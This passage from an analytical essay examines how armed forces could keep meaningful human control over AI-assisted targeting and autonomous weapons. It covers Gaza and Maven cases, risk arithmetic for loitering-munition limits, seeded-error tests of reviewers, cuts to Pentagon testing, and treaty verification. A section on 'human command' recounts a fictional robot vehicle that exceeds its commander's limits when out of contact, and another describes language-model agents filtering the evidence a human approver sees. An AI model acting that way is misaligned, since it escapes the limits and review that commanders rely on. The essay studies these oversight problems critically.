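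People also disagree about how much analysts must understand. The Ploughshares Monitor quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". The colonel wanted to understand and monitor the important parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" in the software did. The Ploughshares Monitor argues that the standards of humanitarian law require people to fully understand how the software reached a recommendation. That seems too strict, since few analysts fully understand how a satellite produces an image either. It is not publicly known whether Israel's analysts could see the underlying evidence and knew where the software tended to go wrong.

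Even if the software correctly reports that a militant has arrived home, someone still has to judge proportionality, which depends on who else is in the house. The Israeli soldiers in Shereshevsky's experiments were wary, but analysts in Gaza may have behaved differently.

### Maven and the Iran war, 2026

The Maven Smart System is American software that combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that US Central Command used it extensively against Iran. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

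Those figures measure how fast information moved, not how long people spent considering it. Kahn and colleagues' account of Maven's role gives no error rate, no share of targets that people rejected and no official finding on human review, so it does not establish whether any of the four conditions failed.

A high overall pace is also weak evidence about any particular attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the opening strike on Iran's leaders on 28 February was part of a plan that senior American and Israeli officers had prepared in long consultations. They changed the timing at the last minute because Israeli intelligence indicated that a meeting had moved from the evening to the morning. The attack shows that targets in the same war can receive very different amounts of human attention, though it is not evidence about Maven because Israeli aircraft carried it out.

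Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, it performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This is impressive evidence of efficiency, but whether it is also evidence of good judgment depends on what the additional staff did in 2003.

The force lost little human judgment by replacing staff if most of them copied coordinates between computers or carried messages. But if some of them compared sources and questioned doubtful targets, it lost some chances to catch mistakes. Suppose a group of 2,000 people and a group of 20 each handle 100 targets in a 12-hour shift. The larger group has 240 hours of staff time per target, and the smaller group has 2.4 hours, which could be ample if software does the clerical work. At 1,000 targets a shift, the smaller group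 has about 14 minutes of staff time per target for review and all other work.

The comparison also concerns the two groups' output, so "comparable performance" could mean that they processed similar numbers of targets at similar speed. Comparing their judgment would require a test with deliberately planted errors.

### Caught errors and missing comparisons

The shoot-downs are famous because nobody stopped them, whereas few people hear about it when a crew recognises a false alarm and holds fire. Patriot's two shoot-downs of friendly aircraft in 2003 would be consistent with crews catching two of four false alarms that endangered friendly aircraft (50%) or 198 of 200 (99%). Only a record of the false alarms could show which is closer to the truth.

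The Vincennes inquiry reported that American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shoot-down. At least 125 of these challenges were to Iranian military aircraft, and only two were to airliners. Crews evidently handled many tense encounters without shooting down an airliner, but the figures do not show how often they made a mistake and corrected it.

In Gaza and Iran, outsiders often cannot tell what the software contributed to a particular attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that this is difficult to establish without privileged access. Civilian death counts do not show whether an attack killed a family because the software's output was wrong, an address was outdated, a commander accepted the risk, or a weapon missed.

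The cases also don't show how people would have performed without the system. A less capable radar might have given Captain Rogers even less warning. He also had a recent example of the danger of not firing, since an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf the year before. In 2003, crews without Patriot's automation might have spared both friendly aircraft but let some of the nine ballistic missiles through. Hawley considers such engagements too complex and fast for direct human control.

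Without targeting software, the campaign in Gaza might not have been slower and more careful. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems or would attack as widely as their staff could manage. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany think limited capacity has often restrained militaries, because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. If they are right, software that nominates more targets could lead to more civilian deaths even if reviewers caught every mistaken nomination.

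## Limits set before a weapon is activated

If operators cannot reliably supervise a weapon once it is running, people can exercise judgment earlier by limiting what it can do. A commander might let a loitering munition attack only air-defence radars, inside one valley, for 40 minutes, with a single warhead. The commander has time to study maps and question intelligence officers before setting these limits, which hold even if nobody stays alert afterwards.

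But the commander has to predict the conditions in which the weapon will strike. As the ICRC reads the law, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it could make will be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, even if circumstances change in ways the commander could reasonably foresee.

### What each limit does

A limit on target types determines which objects can trigger an attack. To set it, the commander must know what signature the weapon looks for and what else in the area has a similar one. The ICRC points out that a weapon looking for the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A weapon looking for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack the trucks of fleeing civilians.

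A limit on area determines which objects the weapon can encounter, and the area's contents usually matter more than its size. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) notes that a munition looking for a missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van around a highway intersection. The commander needs recent information about who lives in the area and which roads they use. It also matters whether the weapon will stay inside its boundary if the enemy jams its navigation.

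Activating the weapon for a shorter time reduces the number of civilians it encounters and gives the commander's information less time to go out of date. The commander has to know how quickly conditions in the area change, for example whether an evacuation convoy is due that afternoon.

Of these limits, a cap on the number of engagements requires the least knowledge from the commander, because it limits the damage even if the commander is wrong about the targets, the area and the timing. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It allows certain weapons that release explosive submunitions only if they carry fewer than ten. Each submunition must also be designed to engage a single object and be able to destroy or deactivate itself.

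### A worked example

Suppose a munition is looking for military vehicles. Let *d* be the number of civilian vehicles that come into its view per square kilometre per hour, *A* the area, *T* the duration and *q* the chance that it wrongly attacks each one. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

$$E = d \times A \times T \times q$$

If the munition encounters 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, it encounters 10 during a two-hour flight over 10 square kilometres. If it has a 2% chance of attacking each, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.2. Doubling both the area and the duration quadruples this to 0.8.

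If vehicles arrive independently, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is $1 - e^{-E}$. The table also shows the results if the commander has misjudged the munition and its true error rate is 20%.

| | 10 km² for 2 hours | 20 km² for 4 hours | 10 km² for 2 hours, error rate really 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles encountered | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Expected wrongful attacks without a cap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
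| Chance of at least one | 18% | 55% | 86% |
| Most wrongful attacks possible with a cap of one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cap hardly changes the result when the forecast is right, but it matters a great deal when the forecast is badly wrong. It has to apply to the whole operation, because a force that launches 50 single-warhead munitions over 50 such areas should expect about nine wrongful attacks, even though no munition can make more than one.

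The formula is close to one that military engineers use. Jacques multiplies the density of objects that the munition could mistake for targets by the chance of attacking each, which gives a rate of false attacks per square kilometre. His formula has no separate term for time because his munition scans each piece of ground once, whereas a loitering munition keeps scanning the same ground as new vehicles arrive.

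An expected value of 0.2 does not make the attack lawful. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. Lawyers could argue about whether an 18% chance meets that standard, but a commander who has done the calculation cannot say the risk was unforeseeable.

### Setting the risk directly

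A planner can also adjust how strong the sensor evidence must be before the munition attacks. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) describes a method in which the designer or mission planner sets a maximum probability of a false attack, then calculates the sensor setting that gives the best chance of hitting a real target within that limit. In the paper's main example, a single-shot munition searches an area containing one real target and, on average, 25 objects that resemble it.

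With no limit on the chance of attacking a false target, the best constant setting gave a 53.5% chance of attacking the real target and a 31.8% chance of attacking a false one. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20%, about 12 percentage points lower, reduced the chance of attacking the real target by only about five points, to 48.3%.

Kish and colleagues also let the setting vary during the flight. With no maximum, the best strategy was to become steadily less selective and to "go for broke" near the end, since an unused munition has no value. For the commander, this is the worst time to lower the standard, because the information behind the launch is then at its oldest. In their example, a varying setting performed at most 3.4% better than a constant one, so a force could forbid varying settings with little loss of performance.

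### How the assumptions can fail

The traffic figure is an average, and war disrupts traffic. If a nearby village starts to evacuate and traffic rises tenfold, the expected number of wrongful attacks in the example rises from 0.2 to 2. The figure also leaves out vehicles already parked in the area at launch.

The calculation assumes that the munition assesses each vehicle once. If it circles back and assesses the same vehicle five times, with an independent 2% chance of error each time, the chance of attacking that vehicle is nearly 10%.

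Errors may also occur together. Suppose the ten vehicles are identical aid trucks, and there is a 2% chance that the software mistakes that model for a military one. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still 0.2, but a munition with enough warheads would attack all ten trucks in one flight out of 50. A cap on engagements is most useful against this kind of failure.

For the same reason, a second munition is an imperfect check on the first. In an example from Jacques, a munition has a 10% chance of mistaking a randomly chosen harmless object for a target. If one munition makes that mistake, a second has a 14.5% chance of making it about the same object, because some objects are more deceptive than others. If both had to agree, they would mistake 1.45% of harmless objects for targets, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated. That is still far below 10%, and in Jacques's simulations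 confirmation by a second munition usually improved the mission's success as well.

Finally, the formula counts only attacks on the wrong object. It leaves out people killed because they were near a correct target, and it counts a mistaken attack on a bus full of passengers the same as one on an empty van.

### The Red Cross case for narrower targets

The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because many other objects are lawful targets only while the enemy is using them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. The bus may look the same throughout, so recognising it is not enough to establish whether it is a lawful target. A tank, by contrast, is very likely to remain a military object between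 launch and attack.

This restriction makes the commander's forecast much easier, but the commander must still consider what will be near the target, since a tank may be parked beside a clinic. The restriction also has a military drawback, because a force fighting a militia that moves its rockets in pickup trucks could not use autonomous weapons against the trucks. The force could still attack them with weapons for which a person selects each target, and this limit seems reasonable given how many pickup trucks belong to civilians.

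The ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people because a person's legal protection can depend on intent and change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may make much the same movements as one preparing to fire it. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base may be a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. The ICRC adds that if an armed force used many such weapons and they could not recognise surrender or injury, they might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

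Soldiers misread surrender too, and better software might recognise more of its signs. That would weaken the ICRC's argument about sensors. But the commander would still be authorising attacks on people whose identity and conduct nobody yet knew. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect everyone in this position, because the crew of a targeted tank may also be wounded or trying to surrender.

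Many states have already made a similar distinction by banning mines that a person sets off while allowing anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC asked for both of its restrictions, which were missing from the draft report before the Geneva experts in August 2026. It also warned that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage, including readable code specifying what the drone should look for. In a weapon built this way, the limit on target types is software on a widely available computer, and anyone who can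 edit the software can remove the limit. A restriction that reviewers approved at the factory may therefore not be there at launch.

### Facts that change after launch

The strongest legal objection to relying on advance limits is that the commander sets them before some of the relevant facts exist. Both sides of the proportionality test can change during a flight. A family may take shelter beside a radar, or the radar may lose its value, for example because ground troops have captured the airfield it was protecting.

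Commanders can make some proportionality judgments before activating a weapon. If several strikes serve one objective, such as disabling an air-defence network, the ICRC accepts that the commander may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. The commander can also assume the worst plausible number of civilians near each possible target, and launch only if the attack would still be proportionate. This works for an isolated radar site but would rule out most attacks near homes.

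The duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after launch, so the ICRC holds that neither instructions given beforehand nor features such as automatic deactivation are sufficient precautions on their own. A commander who chooses a weapon that nobody can recall cannot then plead that recall was impossible. If another weapon would have allowed a person to intervene and spare civilians, the commander may have been required to use it.

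Advance limits and a means of recall complement each other because the limits protect people when the operator is inattentive or the communications link fails, and recall helps when conditions change in ways nobody predicted.

### Learned software and overconfident commanders

A commander's forecast depends on the weapon behaving as it did in tests. According to ARI, older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace, while machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples. A learned system can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. For example, ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. The model may assign high confidence to wrong answers, so requiring high confidence before an attack would not necessarily prevent mistaken attacks.

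ARI's contrast is fair, but it can make the older systems sound safer than they were. Patriot's rules were traceable, yet it classified a British Tornado as a missile in 2003. Engineers could explain the error afterwards, which helps them prevent similar ones but would not have helped the commander predict this one.

The worked example's estimate of 0.2 expected wrongful attacks depends on the 2% error rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, testers would need to show the munition about 150 civilian vehicles without a single wrongful attack. If they had shown it only 20, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%, which would mean 1.4 expected wrongful attacks. Even 150 successes in a desert would be weak evidence of how the munition would perform in a snowy forest, or against an enemy who paints military markings on civilian trucks.

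Commanders can misjudge a weapon's reliability for the same reasons operators can, especially since a munition that destroys itself on impact may leave no clear record of what it hit. Commanders have more time to ask how a weapon was tested, but the extra time helps only if someone gives them the results. The US Army failed to give Patriot crews their system's test results before 2003.

The campaign group Article 36, in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, supported limits on targets, duration, area and scale. But it identified a major gap, which is that the draft does not clearly require users to adequately understand the system and its potential effects in the place where they use it. Commanders need that understanding to set effective limits, because a commander who does not know what confuses the weapon cannot tell a safe area from a dangerous one.

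### Human command instead of human control

Some military researchers think "control" is the wrong standard. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating an autonomous system more like a subordinate officer. Under "mission command", the command philosophy of most Western armed forces, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. A machine would likewise act alone within the commander's intent and report back when certain events occurred.

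Hepworth and colleagues argue that continuous control needs a data link, which an enemy will try to jam, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. *Stop Saying "AI"* notes that many systems become autonomous only when their link fails, and then operate within constraints that people have set in advance. Command also fits how armed forces already assign responsibility, through orders and a chain of command.

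Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle tries to send a message, but it has no signal and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves, and Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as a success.

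It is probably acceptable for an ambulance to exceed its set limits when it cannot reach its commander. For a weapon, this would defeat the purpose of setting limits, because they would no longer apply when nobody could correct a mistake. The American directive would instead have the weapon break off or request further input. A version of human command for weapons would need to separate preferences, which the machine may trade against each other, from limits that it may never exceed.

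A deeper disagreement is about prediction. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach "does not attempt to predict the actions of the machine agent". They aim instead to shape its choices through constraints and training. The ICRC would prohibit any autonomous weapon whose effects its user cannot sufficiently predict. Human officers are unpredictable too, but they share a commander's understanding of what an order is for, and a court can punish them for exceeding it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust between officers does not extend to machines.

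#### When an AI agent interprets the order

Davidovic argues that AI agents built on large language models make judgment before launch less meaningful. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" would break the order into smaller goals, decide which sensors to use and change its priorities as new information arrived. It would also draw on its memory of earlier events, so it might respond differently to two situations that looked identical to the commander. Even a written rule about when to consult a person might depend on the language model's interpretation of it.

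Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but argues that after enough reinterpretation, neither the commander's intent nor the developer's explains why one target was hit and another was not. A person's final approval may not solve this problem if an agent chose the evidence that person saw. Davidovic compares the person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out the alibi.

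This is a serious problem for orders in ordinary language, but less so for some of the limits discussed here. Simple software can enforce a boundary on a map, a time limit and a maximum number of engagements without interpreting anything, and Davidovic recommends safeguards that no language model interprets. A limit on the type of target is harder to protect, because applying it requires deciding whether an object is a "military vehicle". The limits also lose much of their value if an agent proposed them. If a commander approves a search area because an agent reported it empty, software can enforce the boundary, but the report may be wrong.

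### The same limits in three settings

The table compares air defence at sea with a loitering munition over a front line and over a town. The numbers are invented and based on 150 people in an airliner, two in a civilian vehicle, and no cap on engagements.

| | Air defence at sea | Munition over a front line | Same munition over a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helps the commander | Missiles are military by nature; flight plans show most civilian traffic | Most civilians have left | Few reliable exclusions |
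| What can go wrong | An airliner or friendly aircraft off its expected route | Decoys, ambulances, late evacuees | Dense traffic; people beside or inside the target |
| Civilian objects encountered | 8 airliners in 4 hours | 10 vehicles in 2 hours | 1,000 vehicles in 2 hours |
| Chance of attacking each | 0.01% | 2% | 2% |
| Expected wrongful attacks | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Expected deaths from them | 0.12 | 0.4 | 40 |

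At sea, the gun's range already limits the area, and the commander can switch on automatic mode only when an attack seems likely. Mistaken attacks should be very rare, but a single one could kill everyone on an airliner. The gap between sea and front-line use is therefore much smaller in expected deaths than in the number of mistaken attacks. The most useful preparation is to find out which aircraft are due in the area.

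Whether a flight over the front line is defensible depends heavily on how recent the commander's information is. A short flight may be defensible just after a reconnaissance drone has searched the ground, but may not be a day later if families have come back to collect their belongings.

Over the town, the munition would attack a civilian vehicle within about six minutes on average, unless it found a real target first. Limiting it to one warhead would prevent a second wrongful attack but would do little to prevent the first. To bring the expected number of wrongful attacks back to 0.2, the commander would have to reduce the area to 0.4 square kilometres and the flight time to half an hour. With limits that tight, it would usually make more sense for a person to choose the target.

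Even a weapon that identified every target correctly could harm civilians in a town, because an attack on a tank can kill people in the next building or cut off a district's water. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would rule out any use in the town, and would allow use on the front line only if the commander had good evidence that neither was present there.

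## Evidence that would show whether a human-control requirement is met

An armed force that claims people control its autonomous weapons may mean that its equipment and procedures allow judgment, that trained crews exercise judgment in tests, or that crews exercise it in real operations. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a force can confirm that a console's abort button works without knowing whether operators would press it in time.

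An inspector can examine a weapon system and its procedures to establish whether the system allows operators to exercise judgment. Civilian regulators already do something similar. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, although it exempts purely military ones. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists ways to verify compliance, such as checking whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary.

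*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes what an auditor's checklist might include: the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. Such checklists are easy to apply, but oversight can pass them and still not work. The Patriot crews of 2003 had completed their training and could hold fire, so they would have met at least two of these three requirements.

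As an alternative, Langer and colleagues describe having people monitor a system for a set time and recording whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. This takes money and expertise, the results may not carry over to other settings, and nobody knows how often to repeat the test after software updates or changes of staff. They suggest a compromise in which auditors start with a checklist and test people if its results are unclear. For weapons, auditors should test crews even after a clear pass on the checklist, because a pass is no evidence that crews catch errors.

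### A test with seeded errors

An army that wants to test the analysts who review nominated targets should choose ordinary analysts from the units that will use the software, not the developers or the best instructors. The analysts should work a full shift at the pace the army expects in war, with a commander waiting for their answers. Most of the nominations should be correct, but a few should contain planted errors of the kinds the software makes, such as an outdated address, a phone that now belongs to someone else or a school missing from the file. The testers must know the truth about every target, so they could build the files from past cases that investigators have resolved.

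Testers should count both the errors analysts catch and the correct targets they reject. They should also give the same cases to analysts working without the software, and record what the software would have done alone. If analysts with the software approve as many wrong targets as the software alone would, their review has prevented no mistakes. If they approve more wrong targets than unaided analysts do, the software has made their judgment worse. Gaube and colleagues reserve "synergy" for cases where people and AI together outperform either alone. That is a higher standard than catching some errors, and a force should decide in advance which standard it claims to meet.

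A test of human control over an operator-supervised weapon would have a crew monitor a simulated air-defence console for a full shift. At some point, the software would label a friendly aircraft as a missile, and the testers would measure whether the crew stopped the engagement in time. The simulation would also have to include correctly labelled missiles, to show whether the crew stopped justified engagements too.

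For a loitering munition, the test should measure how accurately commanders can predict what it will attack. Commanders would set the limits and predict how many objects of each type the munition would attack, and testers would then fly it, or a good simulation of it, over the area. If commanders give ranges they are 90% sure of, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the actual number.

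### How many errors a test needs

If a crew misses a share *m* of errors, and each error is an independent trial, its chance of catching all *n* errors is $(1-m)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a limit, *n* must be large enough that a crew exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all. A 5% limit requires 59 errors, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The table shows how many more are needed if the limit is stricter or the testers allow some misses.

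| Misses allowed | To show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 errors | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A short test also fails many good crews. A crew that misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching all 59. A test with 181 errors and four allowed misses gives the same assurance about the 5% limit, and this crew would pass it about 70% of the time.

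Realistic tests take a long time because real errors are rare. If one nomination in 100 is wrong, a test with 59 errors requires 5,900 nominations, or about 98 hours of work at one minute per nomination. If an air-defence crew sees one mislabelled aircraft in each four-hour watch, the same test takes 236 hours, and showing a miss rate below 1% would take almost 1,200 hours. Comparing two groups requires about 200 errors in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 80% and 90%.

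An army can divide these tests among many analysts, but the result then describes the average analyst. If 59 analysts each face one error and all of them catch it, a few may be poor analysts who were lucky. The errors also have to vary, because an analyst who has learned to spot outdated addresses might catch 59 of them in a row and still fail to notice the first time a target is a school.

### Crews who expect a test

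People who know they are taking a test may catch many more errors than they do in ordinary work. Some of the best evidence comes from breast-cancer screening, where radiologists, like analysts with good software, look for something rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case.

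Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and they missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in routine work. A hospital that relied on the announced session would have put its miss rate at less than half the true figure.

Evans and colleagues think the main reason is that cancers were rare in routine work, appearing in only about 1% of cases compared with half of those in the laboratory. People who seldom find what they are looking for tend to stop searching sooner and to dismiss ambiguous signs. The study can't rule out the effects of other differences between a clinic and a laboratory, though Evans and colleagues doubt that the radiologists tried less hard when they thought the patients were real. The 30% figure is based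 on only 50 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

An announced exercise with many errors to catch will probably make crews look better than they are. The published military experiments share this weakness. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the same problem in standard laboratory searches, which often include a target in half the trials, whereas screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

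Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use inserted cases as a routine audit, and an armed force could do the same with false target nominations. In their study, the researchers invented patient names, kept the cases out of the official records and told a radiologist about an inserted case only if the radiologist tried to report it as abnormal. A military version would need a stronger safeguard, because an analyst who missed the error would be approving an attack. The software would have to stop the false nomination from going any further, and someone outside the review team would have to know it was false.

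Secretly planting errors to test the crew of an air-defence battery would be too dangerous in combat. The crew might halt the battery during a real attack, or dismiss a real missile as another test. Testers would have to use simulators, or launchers that cannot fire, without telling crews which watches contain an error.

Inserting too many false cases also changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants in a simulated screening task found more targets when researchers inserted extra ones, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Testers therefore have to insert false cases slowly. At two a week, a unit would need nearly seven months to reach 59.

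### What operational records can show

Most forces will find it easier to collect figures that their software already records. The most obvious is the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that human reviewers reject. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are passive.

| Per 1,000 nominations | Good software, attentive reviewer | Poor software, passive reviewer |
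|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 16 | 15 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 4 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong targets approved | 4 | 135 |

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, since reviewers may be rejecting valid targets. If commanders set a quota for overrides, reviewers can meet it by rejecting unimportant targets. The override rate is more informative when the software's accuracy suddenly changes. If the rate stays at 2% after an update that doubled the software's errors, reviewers have probably not noticed the difference.

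Supervisors can learn more from how decision times vary than from the average. Individual times can mislead, since a quick approval may follow long preparation and a file may stay open for ten minutes while the analyst is away. Analysts who are checking properly should usually take longer when the sources in a file contradict each other. If they spend 20 seconds on every file, the supervisor has a reason to investigate.

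A record of which files analysts opened before approving a target is better evidence that a check was missed than that it was done well. If the only recent image of a house was in a file that nobody opened, nobody compared the image with the target nomination. But an analyst who opened the file may not have looked carefully, and analysts who know that supervisors count clicks will open every file. The record can also make an analyst appear to have missed an image that they saw on a colleague's screen.

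Detailed logs let investigators reconstruct an attack. The Vincennes inquiry did this with the ship's data tapes, but investigators still had to interview the crew to learn what they had believed. Logs need to record what was on the operator's screen at the time, as well as the system's data and the operator's commands. A munition that destroys itself on impact also has to transmit its log before impact.

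After-action reviews can examine why people acted as well as what they did, but reviewers who know how an attack ended tend to judge the decision by its result. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can justify any form of oversight as the best possible. Reviews also tend to concentrate on attacks that drew complaints, and so miss wrong attacks that nobody reported and valid targets that analysts rejected.

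A force could avoid some of these problems by giving independent reviewers a random sample of approved and rejected targets. The reviewers would see the evidence available at the time, but not the decision or the outcome. If they examined 299 approvals and found no wrong targets, the force could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approvals were wrong. This holds only if the reviewers can recognise a wrong target from that evidence, so they would also need later evidence to reach a final verdict.

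### Legal reviews and American operational testing

States have two established ways to examine a weapon before fielding it, legal review and operational testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its members to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but under the Department of Defense directive, the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates a legal review of each weapon submitted for senior approval.

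A legal review concerns the weapon and its intended use more than the skill of any particular crew, but when operators supervise the weapon, its performance is hard to separate from theirs. A weapon that sometimes mistakes airliners for missiles may be acceptable if crews stop nearly all of the mistakes, but unacceptable if they stop only one in ten. Lawyers therefore have good reason to ask for the results of seeded-error tests. Article 36 doesn't require those results, and it doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell what evidence the lawyers saw.

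Operational testing shows whether a weapon works in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. In the United States, DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, oversees this testing for major programmes and others it selects. The directive also puts the office in charge of standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. That data could include overrides and near misses. The office's published reports have sometimes covered operators, as when its fiscal 2015 report criticised Patriot training.

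In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that would cut the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He ordered the cut because, he said, an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

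*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, shows that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The testing office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 but 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop that had several causes. The audit covers testing, not legal review, so it does not show whether the quality of legal reviews has changed.

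GAO concluded that the reorganisation had left the office less able to oversee tests. In an August letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes the audit's finding that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and for about two months they had no access to a central store of test data. Testers can easily miss weak human supervision, because the weapon itself may work perfectly.

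The office's oversight of fast-track programmes is especially limited. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, despite receiving $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. The directive requires the military departments to test autonomous weapons however they buy them. But for most fast-track programmes, the department that wants the weapon also judges the test.

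Hegseth has continued to push for faster buying. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November he issued guidance aimed at the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Faster approval need not mean less testing, but the directive exempts many supervised counter-drone weapons from senior review, so operational tests are one of the few remaining checks on whether their operators can do the job.

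The public can also see less of the results. On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security, although the files were still available at their old addresses on 17 August. POGO believes the removal violates federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report. Members of Congress have demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Some secrecy is reasonable, since disclosing which decoys fool a weapon would help an enemy, but a report could still state how many seeded errors crews caught without describing the errors.

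### Checking another state's weapons

Verification between states is much harder, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. From outside, inspectors can see a bomb bay or a gun but not whether the weapon needs a human command to fire. An attack that an operator watched and allowed also looks the same as one that nobody watched.

Inspecting a weapon's software would not be enough to verify human control. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that armed forces would consider such inspections far too intrusive, and that a state could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. An American commission on AI concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons "is currently technically unverifiable". Altmann agrees that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack autonomously,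 but thinks inspectors could establish afterwards whether a person controlled a particular attack.

Some arms agreements work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, give the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers as examples of rules that states regularly respect. But those weapons offer little military advantage, and a state that fears losing a war to faster machines has a stronger motive to cheat.

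### Sealed engagement records

Gubrud and Altmann propose a treaty under which a person must select every target and order every attack, with an exception for some supervised defences against incoming fire. Their method for checking compliance works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and video of the operator's hands on the controls.
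2. A device at the station computes a "hash" of this record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The device stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second device on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
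5. If the body later has questions about an attack, it asks for the record, computes the hash again and compares the two.

Gubrud and Altmann call the devices "glass boxes" because their design would be public. A weapon that holds the right code was in contact with that control station, and a command that came before the shot could have caused it.

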